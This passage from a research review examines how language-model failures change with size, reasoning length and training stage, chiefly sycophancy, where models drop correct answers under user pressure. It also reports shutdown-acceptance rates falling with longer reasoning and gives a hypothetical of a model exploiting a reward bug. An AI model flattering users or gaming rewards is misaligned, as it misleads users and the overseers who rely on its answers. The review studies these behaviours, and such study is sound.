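Saxena and colleagues make no causal claim. Models sold under one family name may differ in their training data, alignment training and vision encoder, the part that processes images. Larger models may also have seen more of the benchmark questions during training. They treat their significance tests as exploratory because they used the same data to find the cases and to test them. They recommend training several sizes with one published recipe. Thirteen types of question showed inverse scaling in at least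 three families, so a quirk of one company's models is a less likely explanation, but developers may all change their recipes in similar ways as models get larger.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can vary how much computation a model uses on a question without changing its parameters or training. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning made answers worse. In one task, the model must say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

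The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they told the model how much to reason. They asked every question at every level, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results, although a request to think very hard might lead the model to treat a simple question as a trick. Second, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. When the fruit task included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But with this method, the errors may have caused the extra length, since a model that goes wrong early may write more while it tries to recover.

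Larger models and longer reasoning seem to fail for different reasons. Gema and colleagues found that performance declined very little with longer reasoning on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, standard arithmetic tests and most safety questions. Questions about being shut down were a clear exception for Claude Sonnet 4, whose share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning increased. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, so the effect depends on the model as well as the task. The models tested were from the first half of 2025, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

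Later studies have tried to separate the harm done by long reasoning from the difficulty of the questions that prompt it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a model's longer answers were less accurate, but 78% of the problems that drew very long reasoning came from the two hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made this comparison and found that length made little difference on questions that were easy or nearly impossible for the model. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and lower for shorter or longer answers.

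*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) goes further by cutting a single line of reasoning at several points and measuring accuracy at each, which keeps both the question and the earlier reasoning the same. However, it compares the full reasoning with whichever point scored best, so random variation alone can make the full reasoning look less accurate.

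Reasoning is useful, but too much of it can do harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy as typically rising with reasoning length and then falling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites related work that found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. If so, the same amount of extra reasoning could help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

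### Systematic and random errors

An average score doesn't reveal whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

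For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on probabilities. Let *y* be the correct answer, *f* the probabilities the model gives on one attempt, and *f̄* an average over attempts, formed by averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling. Then

E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = KL(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[KL(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

The left side is the average cross-entropy error, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance, where KL measures how far apart two distributions are. Statisticians usually apply such formulas to models retrained on different data, but here the network stays fixed, and the variation comes from random sampling and from changes in the examples in the prompt.

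The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, using how long the largest model reasoned about each question as a measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors became more random or showed little change, although this trend was noisy. Errors were also more random when models reasoned for longer. This was true even among answers to the same question, where longer and shorter reasoning were about equally accurate.

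As released models, the Qwen3 family can't show that size caused these changes. Hägele and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They took a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to predict an optimizer's next step from its current position as it moved toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others. Each trained model then had to reach the lowest point on its own, starting every step from where its last one ended. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did, so a growing share of the remaining error was random. The researchers conclude that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned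 to follow a long path reliably.

Splitting errors into bias and variance doesn't show whether they come from a wrong objective or from limited capability, because limited capability can also cause bias. In the experiment, all the models learned from an optimizer that was heading for the right point, yet the small ones still had substantial bias. Similarly, on NeQA, a model that always overlooks "not" makes a systematic error because it lacks a skill.

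Random errors can also come from a bad objective. Suppose a flawed reward teaches a model to exploit a bug whenever it notices it, which happens in half of its attempts. If we score cheating as 1 and honest work as 0, the total error is 0.5, split equally between bias squared and variance. Half of the error looks random, but fixing the reward would eliminate all of it. Sampling settings can also change the variance, even when training and capability stay the same.

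Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap but not the second. They believe that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed objective, but they warn that if a task did have one, the second gap could come to account for most of the error as models improve.

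The optimizer experiment could test this if a second set of models were trained on an optimizer that heads for the wrong point. If the prediction is right, bias will approach zero as model size increases in the first set, but in the second it will level off at the distance between the wrong point and the right one. That distance would measure the objective's contribution.

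## Does sycophancy rise with model size?

Early studies found that larger models were more sycophantic, but many later studies have found that larger models are less sycophantic or that size makes little difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Researchers may ask a model for its opinion, put a false claim next to a factual question, or challenge an answer the model has already given.

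### Early results on opinion questions

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short user biography that included the user's views, then had them choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, more often picked the answer that matched the user's views. According to Wei and colleagues' summary of the results, RLHF did not reduce this agreement and sometimes increased it. Large models agreed with users even before any RLHF, which suggested that sycophancy could come from pretraining alone. Perez and colleagues pointed out that internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

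Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models on the same kinds of questions, with 1,000 examples for each topic. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. When the researchers removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models no longer favored the answers those users would have chosen, so the agreement was a response to what the user had said.

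In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the questions about language research and got a different result. According to Yao and colleagues, these models were at most very slightly sycophantic, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. The 175-billion-parameter base model chose the user's answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and agreement did not rise with model size. Switching to Anthropic's scoring rule and prompt ending made little difference.

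More recent base models do agree with users. Yang and colleagues gave the opinion questions to three open base models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all three sided with the user on 71% or 72% of them. Part of the difference from older base models may come from scoring, because they had another model judge the written responses and discarded any that took no clear position.

All these base models learned only to predict text, so a difference in objective can't explain why some agree with users and others don't. Size alone can't explain it either, since models with 3 to 8 billion parameters agreed more than one with 175 billion. The remaining possible causes are the pretraining text, the prompt and the scoring. For example, newer text may contain many more conversations with chatbots, but none of these studies varied the text to test whether this matters.

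### Changing the data at a fixed size

Wei and colleagues did vary the data used in later training. They started with four instruction-tuned PaLM models, one with 8 billion parameters, two with 62 billion and one with 540 billion. From 17 public datasets they built 100,000 prompts in which a user agrees or disagrees with a claim, for example that the sentence "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The correct response depends only on whether the claim is true. They trained each model for 1,000 more steps on five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data.

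Before training each model, the researchers removed the claims that it judged incorrectly when it wasn't shown the user's opinion. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, it can't learn from the example that truth matters more than the user's view.

Afterwards, every model repeated users' opinions less often, by 4.7% to 10.0%. The test was fairly demanding because none of the prompts in the new data asked about a matter of opinion. But the reduction was no larger at 540 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so there is no sign that the new data weakened the trend with model size.

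The researchers also tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user stated no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time. When the user agreed with a sum, models of every size tended to agree too. After the additional training, the three larger models rejected the sums almost every time, whatever the user thought. The smallest model got worse and accepted all of them. Wei and colleagues suspect it had passed the filter by guessing, without knowing which claims were true.

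This is further evidence that size is not the whole explanation. It also suggests that the benefit of the data depends on capability, since only the models that could recognize a false sum learned to reject it under pressure. However, the filter left each model with a different subset of the prompts, so the 8-billion-parameter model may have failed because of its own limitations, worse examples, or both.

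### Margin and push

A flip rate, as noted earlier, mixes how strongly a model favors its answer (the margin) with how far a claim moves it (the push). For a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *b* that the claim supports, De Marez and colleagues measure both from the model's probabilities:

margin = log *P*(*a*) − log *P*(*b*), without the claim

push = margin − [log *P*(*a*) − log *P*(*b*), with the claim]

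A model that starts with the correct answer changes its answer when the push is larger than the margin. The table shows the probabilities for two models that receive the same push.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (probability of correct answer) | 1.5 (82%) | 4.0 (98%) |
| Push | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lead after the claim (probability of correct answer) | −1.0 (27%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Flips? | Yes | No |

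Model B's larger margin prevents the flip, but Yao and colleagues point out that a large margin protects a model's wrong answers from correction as well as its right answers from bad suggestions.

Raw log-odds can also mislead. If training multiplied all of a model's log-odds by four, its margins and pushes would both become four times as large, but the same answers would flip as before. The larger margins would look like an improvement and the larger pushes like a new weakness. Comparisons between models should therefore also express the push relative to how much each model's margins vary.

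### A study of 56 models

De Marez and colleagues used this method on 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. Most were either base models or instruction-tuned models, which here means the final product of the developer's post-training.

Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and the researchers averaged over both answer orders to cancel any preference for one position. They used two filters to ensure that a flip meant abandoning an answer the model could produce on its own. The model had to favor the correct answer when there was no pressure, and to produce it at least once in 20 attempts without seeing the options. The model answered most of the remaining questions reliably, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20.

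The researchers then added 13 manipulations to the prompt, one at a time. Eight of these suggested the wrong answer: four statements of the user's belief with rising certainty, three appeals to other people, and a bribe. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a very sure user's belief 47%, and a very unsure user's 17%. The other five manipulations mentioned the user's identity or a reward without suggesting an answer, and they flipped fewer than 1%. So the models were responding to the suggested answer and how it was presented.

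Larger instruction-tuned models flipped less often. The researchers divided each model's questions into quarters by margin, and in every quarter the correlation between size and flip rate was −0.70 or stronger. Base models showed no clear trend, with all correlations weaker than 0.35. Because each model's questions were divided separately, this comparison does not hold margin constant across sizes, and a large model's least certain quarter may still have bigger margins than a small model's.

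Base models improved somewhat in ways that their flip rates didn't show. The researchers compared the smallest and largest models in each family on the same questions and found the following median changes in log-odds.

| From smallest to largest | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Push | +0.85 | −1.44 |
| Lead after the claim | +2.19 | +9.55 |

The rows are medians, so they don't add up exactly. Larger base models favored the correct answer by a wider margin, but a claim also pushed them slightly further away from it. They still avoided 716 of the smaller models' flips, while making 129 new ones. In the instruction-tuned models, the margin grew much faster with size and the push shrank, so both changes made flips less likely.

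Instruction tuning helped consistently only above about 7 billion parameters. In 17 of 23 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model had a lower worst-case flip rate, which is the rate under whichever manipulation worked best on that model. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Below 7 billion, tuning typically raised the worst-case flip rate by 42 percentage points where it made a model worse, and lowered it by only 9 where it helped.

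Most of the benefit came from larger margins. Tuning raised the median margin by 10.75 units of log-odds and the push by 2.67. After the researchers adjusted for the wider spread of log-odds in tuned models, the gain in margin was still substantial, but the difference in push was no longer detectable. Tuned models became more confident in the correct answer without becoming harder to influence. The comparison used 28,704 pairs of observations from only 87 different questions.

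### Does this amount to mediation?

De Marez and colleagues next tested whether margin and push could explain why instruction tuning helps large models more reliably than small ones. For each size and manipulation, they gave the base and tuned models the same average margin and average push. They then simulated the resulting flips and repeated their regression. The share of explained variation due to the interaction between size and tuning fell by about 80% (95% interval 55% to 92%).

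The simulation mostly splits the difference in flips into its components, although it resembles a mediation analysis with margin and push as the mediators. Margin and push together determine whether a model flips, so making them equal on average was almost certain to remove much of the difference. The simulation changed only the averages, so the remaining 20% may come from differences in how widely margins and pushes vary between questions.

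The researchers also didn't change any real model. Training a small model to be surer of its answers might also increase the push, in which case the simulated result wouldn't occur. Better evidence would come from training models of several sizes to have larger margins and checking whether flips fell by the predicted amount.

Even a successful experiment of that kind would not show that capability reduces sycophancy, because a model's margin (its lead over its second choice) can grow a lot with little change in capability. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied models' typical margin by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points.

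The 80% describes the interaction between size and tuning, not the overall effect of size on sycophancy. The study used released models, so each developer may have tuned its small and large models differently. Tuning worked better above 7 billion parameters, but this could be because developers used better methods on larger models or because the same methods affect larger models differently.

### Do the gains continue beyond 10 billion parameters?

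Other studies of false claims in the prompt suggest that most of the improvement happens among small models. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 instruction-tuned models on about 42,000 factual questions, with the user's claim worded in 21 ways. Larger models abandoned fewer correct answers, but the trend was strongest between 1 and 10 billion parameters and leveled off after that. Larger models were no better at correcting their mistakes when the user suggested a different wrong answer.

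In the same study, more accurate models abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers under pressure (a correlation of −0.73). Accuracy also generally rose with size, so this correlation cannot show whether accuracy or size mattered.

Yao and colleagues studied larger models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion. Over this range, the margins of base models hardly grew. The push did not shrink in either base or instruction-tuned models, and among the tuned Qwen models it was greatest at 32 and 72 billion. De Marez and colleagues found that larger tuned models were pushed less, but their comparison started with much smaller models. Both results would fit an improvement that occurs mostly below 10 billion parameters.

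Models of similar size can also differ greatly. In an exploratory analysis, *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt affected models' answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to these cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely. A trend line through released models may therefore depend a good deal on which models the researchers chose.

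The source of the claim also matters. Yao and colleagues found that as models grew, they gave more weight to a professor relative to the user. In the smallest tuned Qwen2.5 model, the user's claim had 0.25 units more influence than a professor's, but in larger ones it had as much as 1.8 units less. Two studies of the same models could therefore find different trends if one attributed the false claim to the user and the other to an expert.

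### Challenges in a second turn

The strongest recent evidence that larger models are more sycophantic comes from conversations where the user objects to an answer. Blank and colleagues selected 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in 11 ways that didn't suggest a different one, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Qwen3-32B gave up its correct answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

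That ratio is large mainly because the small model almost never changed its answer. The difference was 13 percentage points. The researchers also tried six challenges that named a particular wrong answer, and these produced different results.

| Model | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
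| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |

When the user named no alternative, sycophancy rose with size in the Qwen and Llama models but fell in OLMo 2. When the user named a wrong answer, the largest model in each family gave in less often than the smallest, though the difference in Qwen3 was small. The 22.5-fold increase therefore applies only to one family and one type of challenge.

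Qwen3-0.6B did yield to pressure, giving up 59% of its correct answers when the user named another one. Perhaps it tends to repeat whichever answer appeared most recently in the conversation, which would be its own after a vague objection and the user's after a specific one. If so, its 0.6% figure results from copying and is little evidence of independent judgment. Researchers could test this by having the user mention another option without endorsing it.

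Every model answered all 1,000 questions correctly, but the larger models may have been much more confident in their answers, so the problem of margin remains. If so, the rise in Qwen3 is more striking, because the larger model changed answers in which it had more confidence. The models also differ in ways other than size. Blank and colleagues use them mainly as teachers for other models, and their controlled experiments vary the source of the training data, not the size of the model being trained.

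### Why do the tests disagree?

An opinion question has no correct answer for a model to know, so to agree with the user, the model only has to work out which option fits the user's biography. Larger models may be better at this, as Wei and colleagues suggested. Suppose a model that identifies the matching option picks it 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses between two options. If a small model identifies it on 20% of questions and a large one on 90%, they will agree with the user 58% and 86% of the time. Agreement rises with size even though both models are equally likely to pick the matching option once they identify it.

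Wei and colleagues' experiment with false sums provides some support for this explanation. The user openly agreed with the false sum, so even a small model could infer which answer the user wanted, and models of every size tended to agree. A more direct test would ask each model which option the user prefers, then compare sizes only on the questions where the model identifies that preference correctly. If agreement still rose with size, better inference would not fully explain the increase.

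Knowing a fact makes a model less likely to agree with a false claim about it. A larger instruction-tuned model usually has a bigger margin in favor of the correct answer, so the same pressure changes fewer of its answers. But capability can also make a claim more persuasive. According to De Marez and colleagues, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024) found that explanations for an answer influenced larger Llama 2 chat models more than smaller ones. A model may need a certain level of skill before a plausible but wrong explanation can mislead it.

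A large margin protects an answer less when the user disagrees after the model has given it. In Yao and colleagues' tests of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the sentence "I think the answer is X" flipped 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. In the second case, most of these models gave up their most confident answers nearly as readily as their least confident ones. They seem to have learned to comply when a user disagrees. Yao and colleagues trace this habit to post-training, and it varies with the training recipe. Since recipes differ between model families, there is little reason to expect a single trend with size.

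The neutral question that researchers use as a baseline can change the direction of a result. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 released models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and compared their answers to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?" In five of six families, the oldest models agreed at least as much with the "right?" wording as with the neutral question, while the newest agreed less.

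This apparent progress against sycophancy disappeared when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", because adding "right?" then reduced agreement in old and new models alike. When users said they had already settled on Luna, 105 of the 106 models agreed more, by an average of 24 percentage points. Developers don't publish the sizes of closed models, and as Parikh acknowledges, the study can't separate the effect of capability from that of release date.

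## At which stage of training does sycophancy appear?

Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training shows at which stage sycophancy appeared, with the parameter count held fixed. The comparison can't show whether the objective, the data or a change in capability caused it, because a new stage usually changes all three.

Post-training changes a model's capability, which is easy to overlook because scores on knowledge tests hardly move. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU stayed between 56% and 58% across the four training stages of OLMo 2 7B. Post-training teaches models to hold a conversation, which many base models can barely do. Base models are therefore hard to test for sycophancy, and much of the disagreement among recent studies comes from how researchers tested them.

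### Two behaviors with different origins

Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model. They tested the checkpoints using four multiple-choice datasets and 40 sentences that named an answer, such as "I insist the answer is B" or a remark from a stranger who is nearly always wrong.

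To test whether base models weigh sources in the same order as their descendants, the researchers chose ten pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair moved the model more. Across five lineages and four datasets, the base model and the final model agreed on 196 of 200 comparisons. They even shared oddities, such as being moved more by a professor who "said" the answer was B than by one who "insisted" on it. A base model and its descendant are unlikely to share a quirk like that by coincidence, so this is good evidence that the order comes from pretraining.

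Agreement about the order of the sources does not show how large their effects were, however. Much of the effect was not deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, an endorsement from a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of that neutral sentence. In the final OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models it added two to four units, while Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 stayed close to their base model. Pretraining set the order of the sources, and some post-training recipes then widened the gaps between their effects.

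Models' tendency to give up correct answers in conversation developed differently. After a model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by margin, a measure of the model's certainty. The three base models they could test gave up at most 20% of their answers in any fifth, except for the two least certain fifths in Qwen2.5. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. The behavior was already present after SFT. Tülu 3 gave in most often at that stage and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage.

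Some kinds of reply did make base models change their answers. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the Llama 3.1 base model switched its answer on about half of the questions, regardless of its margin. The final Qwen2.5 model kept more of its most certain answers than its base model did, so post-training does not inevitably lead to compliance.

In the researchers' tests of larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, post-training affected margins much more than size did. With plain-text prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a typical margin of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model.

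One result suggests that size and post-training act together. No base model of any size clearly discounted the stranger who is nearly always wrong. The Qwen2.5 Instruct models did, by 0.2 units at 7 billion parameters and by 3.6 to 4.3 units at 14 to 72 billion. However, Qwen's developers may have trained their larger models differently, which could explain some of the increase.

### The problem of testing base models in conversation

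A chat model reads a conversation through a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model may have seen few or none of these markers. Researchers can give it the template anyway or rewrite the conversation as plain text, and either choice can change the result. Yao and colleagues had to leave out the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter once the user objected. They also cite an experiment by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after a bare challenge. That result conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found, and the two experiments used models of different sizes and prompted them differently.

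Two papers from overlapping teams show how much the format matters. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families. The researchers added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer from the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. The Llama 3.1 base model switched to the wrong answer 11 times, and the tuned model did so 5,953 times. In four of the five families, the base model switched at most 4% as often as the tuned one. The researchers concluded that alignment tuning largely produces this weakness.

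Both models received the same prompts, which were written for the tuned model. The comparison is unfair if only the tuned model can follow the format. A base model that ignores the question and always gives the same letter will sometimes be right by chance, and no cue will change its answer.

In October, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested base and tuned models in both formats. The table gives flip rates on questions that both models answered correctly without a cue.

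| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat template: base | Chat template: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |

Tuning appears to make Llama and Gemma far more sycophantic when they are tested with the chat template, but it makes them less sycophantic in plain text, which they can read both before and after tuning. In plain text, four of the six models in the study flipped significantly less after tuning. OLMo 2 flipped more, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote instead of the probabilities of the letters.

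The October results also help explain why Qwen2.5 was the exception in the July paper. Its base model often answers correctly in the chat template, so its sycophancy shows up there. The July paper notes that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter their pretraining text and write some of it, which may be how the base model learned the template.

Yao and colleagues had less trouble with the chat template when the claim was in the prompt, probably because they began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which made a letter the natural continuation. Small details like this can determine whether a base model seems sycophantic.

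### Can ordinary assistant training produce the behavior?

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves, which gives stronger evidence than comparing finished checkpoints. They used about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. They then measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer, using questions chosen without regard to how any model had answered them.

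In the chat template, a cue raised that probability by 6 percentage points in the base model and by 47 points after the short fine-tuning. It also raised it by 47 points in the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. In plain text, a cue raised it by 31 points in the base model. SFT can therefore produce this behavior in conversation without any examples of giving in to a user, but much of the tendency was present before SFT.

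Prompting alone had part of the same effect. The researchers placed eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question and compared them with the same text written without the chat roles. One comparison used 41 items that the base model answered correctly under both prompts. These items came from 11 questions, each with up to four types of cue. The model changed its answer on 46% of the items after the exchanges and on none after the plain version. Since no parameter changed, the model must already have been able to follow the cues.

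This makes it doubtful that SFT teaches sycophancy specifically. It may mainly teach the model to use the conversation when answering, including any misleading remarks in it. The exchanges also made the base model more accurate when there was no cue, which fits this explanation. But in these tests the claim came before the model's answer, so they don't show that 200 ordinary examples would also make a model abandon an answer when the user objects without giving a reason, the behavior that Yao and colleagues trace to post-training.

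### Three open pipelines and three kinds of test

Yang and colleagues used broader tests and let the models write full answers. They followed SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from base model to released version. SycEval's prompts dispute correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' questions, described earlier. ELEPHANT's prompts ask for personal advice, and the test measures whether the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. In the table, higher scores mean more sycophancy, and "preference" refers to DPO or, for SmolLM3, a related method.

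| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
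| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all three pipelines, the base model scored highest of any stage shown on the factual test and lowest on the other two. Whether post-training raises "sycophancy" therefore depends on the test, so no single stage can be its origin.

The SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained ones. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the 92% includes any sycophancy the model had before SFT. On opinion questions, Tülu 3's score rose by 21.4 points from base to final model, and 7.2 of those points, about a third, came from DPO. Olmo 3's score rose by 21.9 points, of which 11.7 came in the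 last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Averages can also hide opposite changes. On posts where people had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of Olmo 3's replies that validated the poster from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

The apparent effect of SFT also depends on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. SmolLM3's factual score was 65.9% in the base model, 24.5% after the developers trained it on reasoning text, and 53.4% after SFT. The drop from the base model suggests that SFT helped, but SFT more than doubled the score of the checkpoint just before it.

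### Why do the results for base models conflict?

Base models gave up 59–78% of their correct answers in Yang and colleagues' factual test, but few in Yao and colleagues' test, which used a bare objection. Yang and colleagues' test applied very different pressure. Another model wrote rebuttals that named a wrong answer and often supported it with an invented argument or a fake journal article. Half of the rebuttals came before the question and half after the model's first answer, so the overall score combines the two behaviors that Yao and colleagues separated.

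The prompt wording may also have led base models to change their answers. After a rebuttal, their prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", whereas chat models received the rebuttal as a new user message. Text that follows "Revised Answer:" usually contains a different answer. Repeating the test with "Answer:" would show how much of the base models' high score comes from the word "Revised".

The main difficulty on the social test is incoherent text from base models, which often rambled or invented further turns of the conversation. The researchers had a second model remove such responses, which left only 15–48% of the base models' output. Without this filter, Olmo 3's base model would score 36.9 instead of 52.9, and the apparent jump at SFT would be 47 points instead of 31. Neither figure is clearly right. Incoherent text can't flatter anyone, so counting it makes the base model look less sycophantic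 than it is, but the prompts that got coherent replies may not be typical.

Unequal margins affect the factual comparisons. The fall in SycEval scores after SFT could come from larger margins, a smaller push, or both, and Yang and colleagues did not measure the two separately. Each checkpoint also received rebuttals only on the questions it had answered correctly, so the questions differed between checkpoints.

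Making a model more certain does not necessarily protect it from flipping, however. Gupta and colleagues used activation steering to change the confidence of models from four families. In 13 settings where this worked and accuracy stayed high, raising confidence had no consistent effect on flips, possibly because steering changed the push as well as the margin. If it did, that would also weaken predictions that assume the push stays the same.

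### Does the last stage add more?

Much of the debate is about SFT and preference training, but models can also become more susceptible to misleading cues during the final stage of reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the final models trained from them, for Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 7, 13 and 32 billion. Misleading cues had more influence on the final models in 12 of 13 tests. Eleven of these increases were significant after correction for multiple testing, and the largest was 11.6 percentage points.

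This is surprising because the last stage in these pipelines rewards answers that pass an automatic check rather than answers that people like. This result and the late rise in Olmo 3's agreement on opinion questions suggest that sycophancy can grow even when the reward doesn't depend on human approval. They don't show that the reward caused the growth, because the prompts and the amount of training also changed.

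Sycophancy increased in every test except the one at 70 billion parameters. The final training stage changed that model's weights only 1/45 as much as it changed the 8-billion-parameter model's, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of either model size or reinforcement learning.

The researchers also looked for the change inside the smallest model of each pipeline. Attention patterns determine how much a network draws on each earlier token. When one checkpoint ran with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. This mediation analysis is useful because the researchers set the mediator, the attention patterns, themselves. It shows where much of the change takes place, but not which part of the training caused it.

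### Tracing sycophancy through pretraining

If base models already have the tendency, it must develop during pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for it in 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They had each checkpoint continue texts about a character who was either sycophantic or the opposite. They took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of text as a direction, and tested whether steering with it made the model's writing more sycophantic.

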